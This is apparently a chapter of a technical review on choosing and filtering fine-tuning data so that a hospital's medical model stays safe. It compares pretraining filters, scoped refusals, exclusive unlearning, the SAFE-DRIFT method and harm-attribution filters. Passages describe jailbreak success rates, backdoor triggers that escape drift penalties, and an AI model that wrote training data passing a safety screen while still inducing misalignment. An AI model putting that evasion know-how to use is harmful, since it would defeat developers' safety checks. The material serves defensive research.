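Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on all five questions in equal proportions, and 27 of them learned the hard question. They trained another 40 on the hard question alone, so that every example was relevant, and none of these networks had learned it after two billion examples.

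They call the task fairly contrived and doubt that effects this strong are common in practice. They note that self-driving cars, for instance, do not need training on a broad collection of text. The hospital also has an easier task because it starts with a pretrained model, which has already learned the simple skills. The result applies more to Casper's proposal to train a model from scratch on restricted data. Sasaki and colleagues report a similar failure with language. A model trained from random initial weights on only their medical or mathematical data scored nearly zero because it never learned to write.

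Michaud and colleagues then tried to make a narrow model from a general one by removing parts of Llama-3.2-1B and retraining the rest on Python code. The result predicted code better than a model of the same size trained from scratch on the same amount of data. But after some retraining, removing parts at random worked about as well as removing those that seemed least important for Python. The network evidently did not store programming skill separately from its other abilities, so a developer cannot assume that a smaller specialised model has lost those abilities. The researchers did not test whether theirs had.

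### Removing knowledge before a model learns it

A developer who controls pretraining can keep a model from learning a dangerous subject. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text about biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. They filtered text by its potential for harm rather than its relevance to a target task.

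O'Brien and colleagues filtered their pretraining data in two stages. A keyword search passed any document with fewer than two terms from a blocklist, about 92% of the pretraining documents. A small classifier then checked the rest and removed those it labeled dangerous. This two-stage filter used less than 1% of the computation used for training. In the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword search had flagged, 8.42% of the pretraining set.

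Filtering left the models with much less knowledge of the dangerous subject, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The models remained resistant to relearning the subject even when the researchers fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about it. Earlier safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps.

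They compared filtering with one such safeguard, Circuit Breaking, which trains a model so that harmful material no longer produces its usual internal representations. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid Circuit Breaking but did not give the filtered models the knowledge they lacked. This is encouraging for the hospital, because its own fine-tuning would not supply knowledge that the base model never had.

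Filtering did not stop a model from using dangerous information supplied in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. Models with Circuit Breaking did not answer well, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied passages. A medical model that searches the research literature would have this weakness.

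A crude filter could also remove texts the hospital needs. "Pathogen" is a blocked term, and a text on hospital infections could easily contain two such terms.

These results seem to conflict with other studies, in which filtering toxic text out of pretraining data sometimes made models easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering affects knowledge and propensities differently. Precise scientific facts come from a small set of documents, so removing those documents removes the facts. A tendency to be rude or to comply with harmful requests doesn't depend on precise knowledge, and a model may need to have seen bad behaviour to avoid it.

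Rosser and Lee's results mostly fit this distinction, since the behaviours they failed to remove were habits of style and attitude. Refusal is a partial exception because, although it is a propensity, it did depend on a limited set of examples.

### Training a model to refuse everything else

The hospital cannot redo pretraining, but it can train the finished model to refuse requests outside medicine. Yunis, Huo and colleagues call this scoping in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (2024). They usually trained on 2,048 requests the model should answer and 2,048 it should refuse with "I cannot answer that."

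The table shows two tests with Mistral-7B-Instruct. In one, the model was permitted to do six kinds of language task, such as summarising and judging sentiment, and the refusal examples came from mathematics and programming. The other reversed these roles. "Unfamiliar" requests are off-task requests of kinds that did not appear in training.

| Method | Language permitted: wrongly refused | Language permitted: unfamiliar refused | Mathematics and code permitted: wrongly refused | Mathematics and code permitted: unfamiliar refused |
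|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 10% | 42% | 16% | 28% |
| Fine-tuning | 1% | 28% | 0% | 52% |
| Circuit Breaking | 10% | 79% | 16% | 96% |
| Probe on the model's activations | 19% | 91% | 4% | 93% |

An instruction in the system prompt was clearly not enough. Fine-tuned models almost never refused permitted requests, but they let through many unfamiliar off-task ones, especially when their refusal examples covered only mathematics and programming. In experiments that varied the number of off-task subjects, fine-tuning worked much better as the number grew, while Circuit Breaking did relatively better with few subjects. Circuit Breaking was also much harder to tune. Most methods worked quite well with as few as 128 examples.

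Scoping therefore needs varied off-task examples, which a relevance filter removes. The hospital could run the filter and then reuse a sample of the rejected questions about cooking, travel and programming, replacing each answer with a refusal. Only the questions need to be varied, so the quality of the original answers would not matter.

Scoping still leaves the unwanted abilities in the model. Yunis and colleagues compared internal representations before and after training and found that fine-tuning had changed only those near the end of the request. They think this leaves the model open to attack. Circuit Breaking, which changed representations throughout the request, resisted adversarial prompts better.

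### Forgetting everything outside the task

Exclusive unlearning tries to go further by making the model forget whatever the developer has not chosen to keep. Sasaki and colleagues combine two aims in one loss:

loss = λ × (average log-probability of the model's own text) + (1 − λ) × (prediction error on the retained data)

For the first term, the model generates varied text, and training makes that text less probable. This pushes its predictions towards giving every token in the vocabulary an equal chance, which would produce gibberish. The second term is ordinary fine-tuning on medical instructions, which preserves the model's medical knowledge. The developer sets λ to balance the two terms. When the model's predictions for a request are close to uniform, the system returns a fixed refusal instead of gibberish.

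Like a relevance filter, the method is attractive because it needs a description of the task but no list of harms. The table compares it with fine-tuning on the medical data alone. Jailbreaks are harmful requests inside prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

| Model and training | Average on four medical tests | Jailbreak success |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, original | 42.9% | 18.1% |
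| Medical fine-tuning only | 45.0% | 60.3% |
| Exclusive unlearning | 44.7% | 0.1% |
| OLMo-2-7B, original | 50.6% | 29.2% |
| Medical fine-tuning only | 48.0% | 45.9% |
| Exclusive unlearning | 47.5% | 0.3% |

The two training methods used the same medical data and produced similar medical scores, but the resulting models differed greatly in safety. Selecting relevant data determines which tasks a model is trained on, but these models became much safer only when training also suppressed behaviour outside those tasks.

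The suppression also worsened OLMo-2-7B's performance outside medicine. Its score on school mathematics problems fell from 71.3% to 0.4%. A hospital that wanted its model to work out doses would have to retain examples of those calculations in the training data, along with examples of every other ordinary skill its staff rely on.

Sasaki and colleagues think the method works because the model represents harmful requests far from medical ones. After the forgetting, the model kept some of its ability to answer general questions close to medicine, such as those about health or biology. By the same reasoning, it might still answer harmful requests about drugs or poisons, which the tests did not cover separately.

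Further fine-tuning also undid some of the forgetting. When Sasaki and colleagues fine-tuned one of these models on 400 ordinary examples from Alpaca, attack success rose to about 40%. They conclude that the method suppresses harmful abilities without erasing them, and recommend it only for models that nobody will fine-tune again. A hospital that updates its model whenever treatment guidelines change would have to repeat the unlearning and the safety tests each time.

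## Selecting for the task while limiting other changes

Trained refusals and unlearning restrict a model after it has learned its task. A developer can also try to prevent unwanted changes earlier by scoring each training example on both how much it helps with the task and how much it changes the model elsewhere.

A relevance score such as that of LESS cannot both select for the task and limit other changes, because it does not distinguish a harmless side effect from a harmful one of the same size.

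### A price for each direction

Jung and colleagues designed SAFE-DRIFT, published in November 2026, to add the missing score. Besides the candidate pool and the target set, it needs a reference set of prompts outside the task, on which the model's behavior should not change. The hospital's reference set might contain everyday questions, arithmetic problems and requests that the model should refuse.

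The reference set doesn't need correct answers because SAFE-DRIFT uses the original model's own answers as the standard. This makes the set easy to collect, but it also means the method aims to preserve the original model's faults as well as its strengths.

Off-target drift is the change that fine-tuning causes in the model's predictions on these prompts. Jung and colleagues measure it by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every possible output the same probability and grows as their predictions move apart. If fine-tuning changes the parameters by a small amount Δθ, then

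drift ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

F is the Fisher information matrix of the reference set. To estimate it, the developer has the original model answer each reference prompt and computes s, the gradient of that answer's log-probability with respect to the model's parameters. The estimate is the average of s sᵀ over all the answers.

The matrix assigns each direction in which the parameters can move a weight λ, which ranges from near zero upward depending on how strongly movement in that direction affects the answers to the reference prompts. Moving a distance d along a direction with weight λ adds ½ λ d² to the drift, so moving twice as far adds four times as much drift.

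SAFE-DRIFT uses these prices in five steps.

1. **Target gradient.** It averages the gradients of the target examples, as other gradient methods do.
2. **Working directions.** A full Fisher matrix would be far too large, so SAFE-DRIFT keeps only the most expensive directions from the reference set and adds some of the main remaining directions from the target and pool gradients. In a medical experiment, it kept 64 of the first kind and 16 of the second.
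3. **Drift budget.** The developer chooses the largest drift to allow, called ρ, and a maximum length for the update.
4. **Ideal update.** SAFE-DRIFT works out which update would lower the target loss most within those limits. When both limits matter, the answer is proportional to −(F + αI)⁻¹ g, where g is the target gradient. This divides each component of the gradient by its price plus a constant α, called the damping.
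5. **Greedy selection.** Starting from an empty training set, SAFE-DRIFT repeatedly adds the example that brings the set's combined update closest to the ideal one. Mismatches along expensive directions count for more.

The budget for other changes determines the damping, α. With a large budget, α is large, the penalties on different directions hardly matter, and the ideal update is close to the plain target gradient that LESS uses. With a small budget, α is small and the update moves less along the heavily penalized directions.

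SAFE-DRIFT first scores each example alone to make a shortlist for the greedy step. The score is the example's alignment with the target minus a penalty for the size of its update, using weights for each direction set by the reference set. A highly relevant example can therefore be left out if its penalty is large. The greedy step then accounts for the examples already selected, so it can pass over an example that would be useful alone but adds too much to a heavily penalized direction that earlier choices have already added to.

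### Two directions at different prices

Suppose a model can change in only two directions, with penalties of 25 and 1, and the target gradient is (3, 1). Training moves against the gradient, but the minus signs don't matter here. The gain is the first-order estimate of how much the target loss falls.

The plain update follows the target gradient. Scaled to length 1, it is (0.949, 0.316). The gain is 3 × 0.949 + 1 × 0.316 = 3.16, and the drift is ½ × (25 × 0.949² + 1 × 0.316²) = 11.3.

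With a damping of 1, the first component becomes 3 / (25 + 1) = 0.115 and the second becomes 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. Scaled to the same length, the damped update is (0.225, 0.974). It gains 1.65 at a drift of 1.1, which is about half the gain with a tenth of the drift.

A developer could also reduce drift by training less. The last row of the table shows a plain update that is short enough to cause the same drift as the damped one.

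| Update | Expensive direction | Cheap direction | Gain | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, length 1 | 0.949 | 0.316 | 3.16 | 11.3 |
| Damped, length 1 | 0.225 | 0.974 | 1.65 | 1.1 |
| Plain, length 0.313 | 0.297 | 0.099 | 0.99 | 1.1 |

At equal drift, the damped update gains two-thirds more than the shortened one, so changing the update's direction sacrifices less gain than training less does. This advantage depends on the target gradient having a useful component in a direction that causes little drift. If the gradient were (3, 0), both updates would point the same way, and the developer could reduce drift only by accepting a smaller gain.

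### What the drift budget guarantees

A limit on drift also limits how much more often the model can misbehave on the reference prompts. For any set of bad answers the developer defines, the average rise in their probability is at most √(drift / 2). With a drift of 0.02, the average rise is at most 10 percentage points.

The formula offers little protection at some of the budgets Jung and colleagues used. In the medical experiment they used a budget of 1, which would allow a rise of 71 points. The limit is also an average over the reference prompts, so a few prompts could change much more than the rest.

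The budget also does not guarantee a limit on the finished model's drift. The chosen examples match the ideal update only approximately, and SAFE-DRIFT keeps adding examples until it has the required number, even if the later ones make the match worse. The theory also describes one small step, whereas fine-tuning takes many. In one set of medical runs, the measured drift after fine-tuning was about 4. Jung and colleagues therefore recommend treating ρ as a setting to tune on held-out data.

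### Four tasks, three runs each

Jung and colleagues tested SAFE-DRIFT on four tasks with versions of OLMo-2-7B. They compared it with random selection, DSIR, LESS and a method that favours varied gradients. The table shows the average change from the original model over three training runs, in percentage points, for all but the varied-gradient method. "Protected" marks the tests used as proxies for behaviour outside the task.

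| Task, pool size and share kept | Test | Random | DSIR | LESS | SAFE-DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, 20,000, 15% | HumanEval | +13.6 | +12.2 | +11.6 | +13.2 |
| | StereoSet (protected) | +0.54 | +1.16 | +1.00 | +0.15 |
| Medicine, 2,000, 25% | MedQA | +3.3 | +3.9 | +2.1 | +1.5 |
| | TruthfulQA (protected) | −6.9 | −8.3 | −6.2 | −3.8 |
| | BBQ (protected) | −2.6 | −0.4 | +1.4 | +0.7 |
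| Emotional support, 5,000, 10% | ESConv | +4.7 | +3.9 | +5.3 | +3.9 |
| | GSM8K (protected) | +6.4 | +6.5 | +7.2 | +8.4 |
| Following instructions, 100,000, 5% | IFEval | +3.5 | −0.4 | +2.2 | +4.1 |
| | MMLU (protected) | −0.8 | −0.7 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

StereoSet gives each sentence a stereotyped and an anti-stereotyped ending and measures how often the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped one. The original model scored 64.9, where 50 would mean an even split. The best result on this test is the smallest change from the original score, which leaves the model about as biased as it was. BBQ tests for social bias in answers to multiple-choice questions, and ESConv compares the model's replies with those in real emotional-support conversations.

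The StereoSet row shows that the model's stereotypes changed about twice as much with DSIR and LESS as with random selection. This weakens the safety case for relevance filters. If irrelevant data caused the unwanted changes, selecting the examples most relevant to programming should have left the stereotypes alone.

These differences are too uncertain to show that relevance filtering makes drift worse. The standard deviations range from 0.46 to 0.71 points, so the results overlap widely, and even SAFE-DRIFT's 0.15 could be due to chance. The experiment does show that relevance alone gave no reliable protection. LESS did somewhat better on the other tasks, matching or beating random selection on every protected test, but DSIR did worse than random selection on TruthfulQA.

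In medicine, TruthfulQA scores fell by 3.8 points with SAFE-DRIFT and 6.9 with random selection, but SAFE-DRIFT improved MedQA less than half as much as random selection did, the smallest gain of all five methods. In emotional support, its task gain was well below that of LESS. It kept nearly all of the gain in programming and had the largest gain in instruction following.

Jung and colleagues attribute the medical result to entanglement, meaning that the directions useful for the task also affect the reference prompts. By their measure, 77% of the medical pool helped the task through both the protected directions and the others. For emotional support, the figure was only 8%, and the protected scores rose under every method. A hospital could calculate this figure before training as a rough check on whether limiting drift may reduce medical accuracy.

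The medical ranking changed, however, when Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment with several different reference sets. SAFE-DRIFT had come last on medical accuracy, but this time it came first or tied for first, raising MedQA accuracy by 7.8 to 9.4 points, compared with 6.3 for random selection and 2.2 for LESS. The hospital would therefore have to run its own comparison.

### Predicted and measured drift

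SAFE-DRIFT controls the drift that the Fisher matrix predicts, which does not always match the measured drift. Jung and colleagues tried five models from two families on the programming task. SAFE-DRIFT had the lowest predicted drift on all five but the lowest measured drift on only two, one of them a tie. On OLMo-2-7B, its measured drift was 0.0127, higher than the 0.0106 for random selection and the 0.0098 for LESS.

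Compared with training on the whole pool, SAFE-DRIFT reduced measured drift by 31% to 60% across the five models. Much of this reduction came from using less data. On OLMo-2-7B, SAFE-DRIFT reduced drift by 39%, while a random selection of the same size reduced it by 49%. Comparing against random removal is therefore as necessary here as it is for backdoors.

The researchers also tested two other ways to preserve behaviour. One was replay, which mixes reference examples into the training set. They added 10% or 20% replay examples to the programming data chosen by DSIR, LESS and the diversity method. HumanEval scores then rose by only 1.3 to 5.2 points, and measured drift was higher than for the same methods without replay. This is probably because the replayed examples were fixed StereoSet sentences. Training on a sentence raises the probability the model assigns to it, which changes the model's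 predictions.

The other method worked much better. It added a penalty to the training loss for every departure from the original model's predictions on reference text. The table gives medical results from a separate set of runs. The protected score combines the results of the reference tests.

| Method | MedQA | Protected score | Measured drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSIR | +3.6 | −8.1 | 4.21 |
| SAFE-DRIFT | +3.4 | −3.5 | 4.00 |
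| LESS with penalty | +2.1 | +0.7 | 1.97 |
| Diversity method with penalty | +3.0 | +0.9 | 1.53 |

SAFE-DRIFT barely lowered the measured drift compared with DSIR, although it halved the damage to the protected tests. The diversity method with a penalty cut drift by more than half and kept the protected score steady, with a medical gain only 0.4 points below SAFE-DRIFT's. Medical gains vary by more than a point between runs, so these results don't rank the methods precisely. They do suggest that developers who want to limit drift should consider changing how the model trains as well as which examples it trains on.

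Selecting data with gradients also takes more computation than training on it. In the medical experiment, computing the gradients took about 75 times as much computation as fine-tuning on the chosen examples. LESS needed the same amount for selection, and DSIR needed almost none.

### Choosing the reference set

Jung and colleagues name two main limitations. The predicted drift will be too low if the reference set leaves out a behaviour the developer cares about. The method also relies on small updates, which makes it less suitable for reinforcement learning, where a model can move far from its starting point.

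They tested the first limitation by building the medical reference set from different combinations of BBQ, TruthfulQA and MMLU. SAFE-DRIFT raised BBQ scores by 4.6 points even when the reference set did not include BBQ, while random selection lowered them by 4.9. Some behaviours evidently depend on the same directions, so protecting one can help another. However, TruthfulQA scores fell by 9.3 to 10.5 points with SAFE-DRIFT, compared with 10.7 with random selection, and they fell least when the reference set left TruthfulQA out. Including a behaviour in the reference set therefore did not guarantee that it would survive.

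None of the reference sets contained harmful requests for the model to refuse, so the experiments did not test whether SAFE-DRIFT protects refusals. The hospital could include such requests so that the method heavily penalizes directions that change the model's answers to them. The method might also help against emergent misalignment. This harm spreads to many subjects, so even a general reference set has a good chance of covering some of them.

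Backdoors are a much harder case. If no reference prompt contains the trigger, SAFE-DRIFT may put almost no penalty on the direction that creates the backdoor. A diabetes question containing the trigger would look like an ideal training example if it taught good medicine and changed no reference answer. Jung and colleagues did not test poisoned data, but this weakness follows from how the method sets its penalties.

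### Comparing examples with known harm

SAFE-DRIFT penalises every change on the reference prompts, whether good or bad. Other methods are harm filters, which look for training examples connected with a specific harm. They all need an input that a relevance filter does not, such as samples or a description of the harm.

He and colleagues looked for damaging examples by their similarity to known harmful ones. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, identifies a weakness in this approach. Most words in an unsafe text are harmless, so a score that averages over all of them can also pick out safe text on the same subject.

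The paper's method, DRA, reduces the contribution of these neutral tokens in both the unsafe examples and the training data before comparing them. In tests on jailbreak data and gender bias, it outperformed existing similarity methods and the best earlier detectors, most of which were moderation classifiers. Unlike a classifier, which detects only the categories of harm its designers chose, a similarity score can cover a new harm once someone supplies a few examples.

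Filtering by similarity scores can also make a retrained model safer. Jiao and colleagues removed the 30 training examples that LESS linked most strongly to unsafe behaviour and, in a separate run, the 30 that the guardrail model WildGuard rated worst. In one of their test settings, removing the examples LESS chose improved safety more.

A developer can also trace a bad answer the model has given back to the training data. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) does this using gradients in the model's internal activations, and its tests include harmful content and backdoor poisoning. To trace a backdoor, someone must first have seen the unwanted behaviour, so the method is more useful for investigating an incident at the hospital than for screening a data pool beforehand.

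### The layer that controls refusals

*Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents LARF, a method for finding harmless-looking examples that weaken refusals. It compares the model's representations of examples in the part of the model that has most control over refusals.

To find that part, LARF slightly strengthens or weakens one layer at a time and counts how many requests the model refuses. The test requests are harmless ones that the model tends to refuse by mistake, because small changes affect borderline refusals most. In Llama 3 8B, the 13th layer had the greatest effect. Weakening it sharply reduced refusals, and strengthening it sharply increased them.

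LARF then takes a set of harmful requests and pairs each with both a harmful answer and a refusal. It averages the hidden states of each group at the chosen layer and scores every training example x:

score = cos(x, average harmful answer) − cos(x, average refusal)

LARF scores a training example by subtracting its similarity to refusals from its similarity to harmful answers. A high score predicts that training on the example will weaken refusals. For example, if a numbered guide to using an inhaler has a similarity of 0.62 to the harmful answers and 0.50 to the refusals, its score is 0.12. LARF would rank it as riskier than a guide that scored 0.02, although neither contains anything harmful. DataRx reverses the subtraction to find examples that strengthen refusals.

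Li and colleagues tested the ranking by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B separately on the 1,000 highest-scoring and the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples from Alpaca. In one safety test, the model gave harmful answers to 39% of requests after training on the highest-scoring examples and 0% after training on the lowest-scoring ones. The rate was 18.5% after training on 1,000 random examples and 3.5% before any fine-tuning.

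Of the 1,000 highest-scoring examples, 872 had answers written as lists, compared with an average of 276 per 1,000 across Alpaca. Their answers were also about two and a half times as long as average. The result for lists agrees with He and colleagues' findings, but other researchers found that very short answers did the most damage. A developer therefore can't replace the score with a simple rule about format or length.

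Removing high-scoring examples from real task data had a much smaller effect. Li and colleagues took 10,000 examples for each of three tasks, removed 2,000 by different methods and fine-tuned three models on the rest. The table shows the share of harmful requests that received a maximally harmful answer after fine-tuning on PubMedQA, the biomedical question set. Bi-Anchoring is He and colleagues' gradient method.

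| Model | Random | LARF | SEAL | Bi-Anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29.25% | 28.75% | 27.75% | 32.75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.00% | 10.25% | 18.00% | 20.50% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25.75% | 20.50% | 23.00% | 22.50% |

LARF helped substantially with Qwen2.5 but made almost no difference with either Llama model. It lowered the rate by 4 to 6 points for all three models on programming data, and by less than a point on mathematics. Task scores stayed within about a point of the random baseline, so a medical developer could use the filter as a precaution with little loss in task performance, but could not rely on it to preserve refusals. Li and colleagues say that filtering data cannot fully prevent the loss of safety and recommend combining it with safer training methods.

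SEAL, the other method compared in the table, scores data with a trained ranker instead of a fixed formula. The ranker is trained by bilevel optimisation, in which one training problem is nested inside another. The inner problem is to fine-tune the model on data weighted by the ranker. The outer problem is to adjust the ranker so that the resulting model does well on a trusted set of safe examples. The developer therefore needs safe examples in advance, but no harmful ones.

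The data that SEAL treats as safe must really be safe. Li and colleagues used a general instruction collection of more than 100,000 examples as its safe data, and they suspect that some of these examples weaken refusals, which would make the ranker favour the wrong data. This might explain why SEAL left Llama 3.1 less safe than random removal did. Li and colleagues also designed a competing method, and SEAL might do better with a safe set chosen by its own developers. SEAL took six hours on eight processors to filter Alpaca, while LARF took half an hour on one.

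### Tracing data to a trait

Some harms are easier to describe as a trait than as a set of bad answers. *Concept Influence* (Kowal et al., 2026) links training data to a direction inside the model that represents a concept, such as being evil or sycophantic. This direction leaves out much of the unrelated wording and subject matter in the particular test answers that ordinary influence functions use.

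The developer needs to know which trait to look for and be able to find its direction in the model, usually by comparing activations on text that does and doesn't show the trait. In Kowal and colleagues' tests, this method separated aligned from misaligned training data more cleanly than ordinary influence functions did. Training on a full set of insecure code produced a model with an "evil" score of about 1%, compared with around 10% when training on only the most influential examples.

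That result shows that the score picked out potent examples, since a small part of the data did more harm than the whole. The hospital needs the reverse test, which is whether removing such examples makes the model safe. Rosser and Lee found that removing the examples most strongly linked to a behaviour often fails to remove the behaviour.

Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, reports a more successful removal in *probe based data attribution* (February 2026). The work examines OLMo 2's preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as accepted and the other as rejected. During this stage, the model began to comply with some harmful requests, although nobody had planted the behaviour. The researchers could see it appear because OLMo 2's developers had released copies of the model from before and after that stage.

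They represented the behaviour as a vector in the model's activations, ranked the preference data against it and selected the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs. Repeating the training without these pairs cut the rate of harmful answers by 62%, to 2.9%. Keeping the pairs but swapping their accepted and rejected labels cut it by 78%, to 1.7%.

Two differences from Rosser and Lee's experiment may explain the success. Preference pairs are labelled with the answer the model should favour, so their effect may be easier to trace than a faint pattern spread across ordinary examples. The behaviour also involved refusing or complying, and refusal was the one behaviour that Rosser and Lee could reliably weaken by removing data. The hospital could try the method if its model's refusals changed during training, provided it had saved a copy of the model from before the change. It would still need broad testing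 to notice the problem first.

### Data written to pass a safety screen

The tests of DRA, LARF and the concept scores mostly used data that nobody had adapted to the filter. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, October 2026) reports a stress test at Anthropic of the harder case, in which an AI model wrote the training data and could practise against a safety screen. After enough attempts, the model produced data that passed the screen and still made a model trained on it misaligned.

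A supplier who can see a harm filter's scores can therefore tailor data to them, just as with a relevance filter. This doesn't take unusual skill, because an AI model can search for data that gets the desired score.

The hospital can make the search harder by keeping its unsafe examples and reference prompts private, withholding scores from suppliers and limiting how often they may resubmit rejected data. It could also require data to pass two different kinds of score, as CONCERT does for ordinary selectors, but nobody has tested that defence against a writer who can practise beating it. The hospital should keep some test prompts out of the filtering process. If it uses the same prompts to choose the data and to judge the finished model, the test may miss problems caused by data that the filter wrongly accepted.
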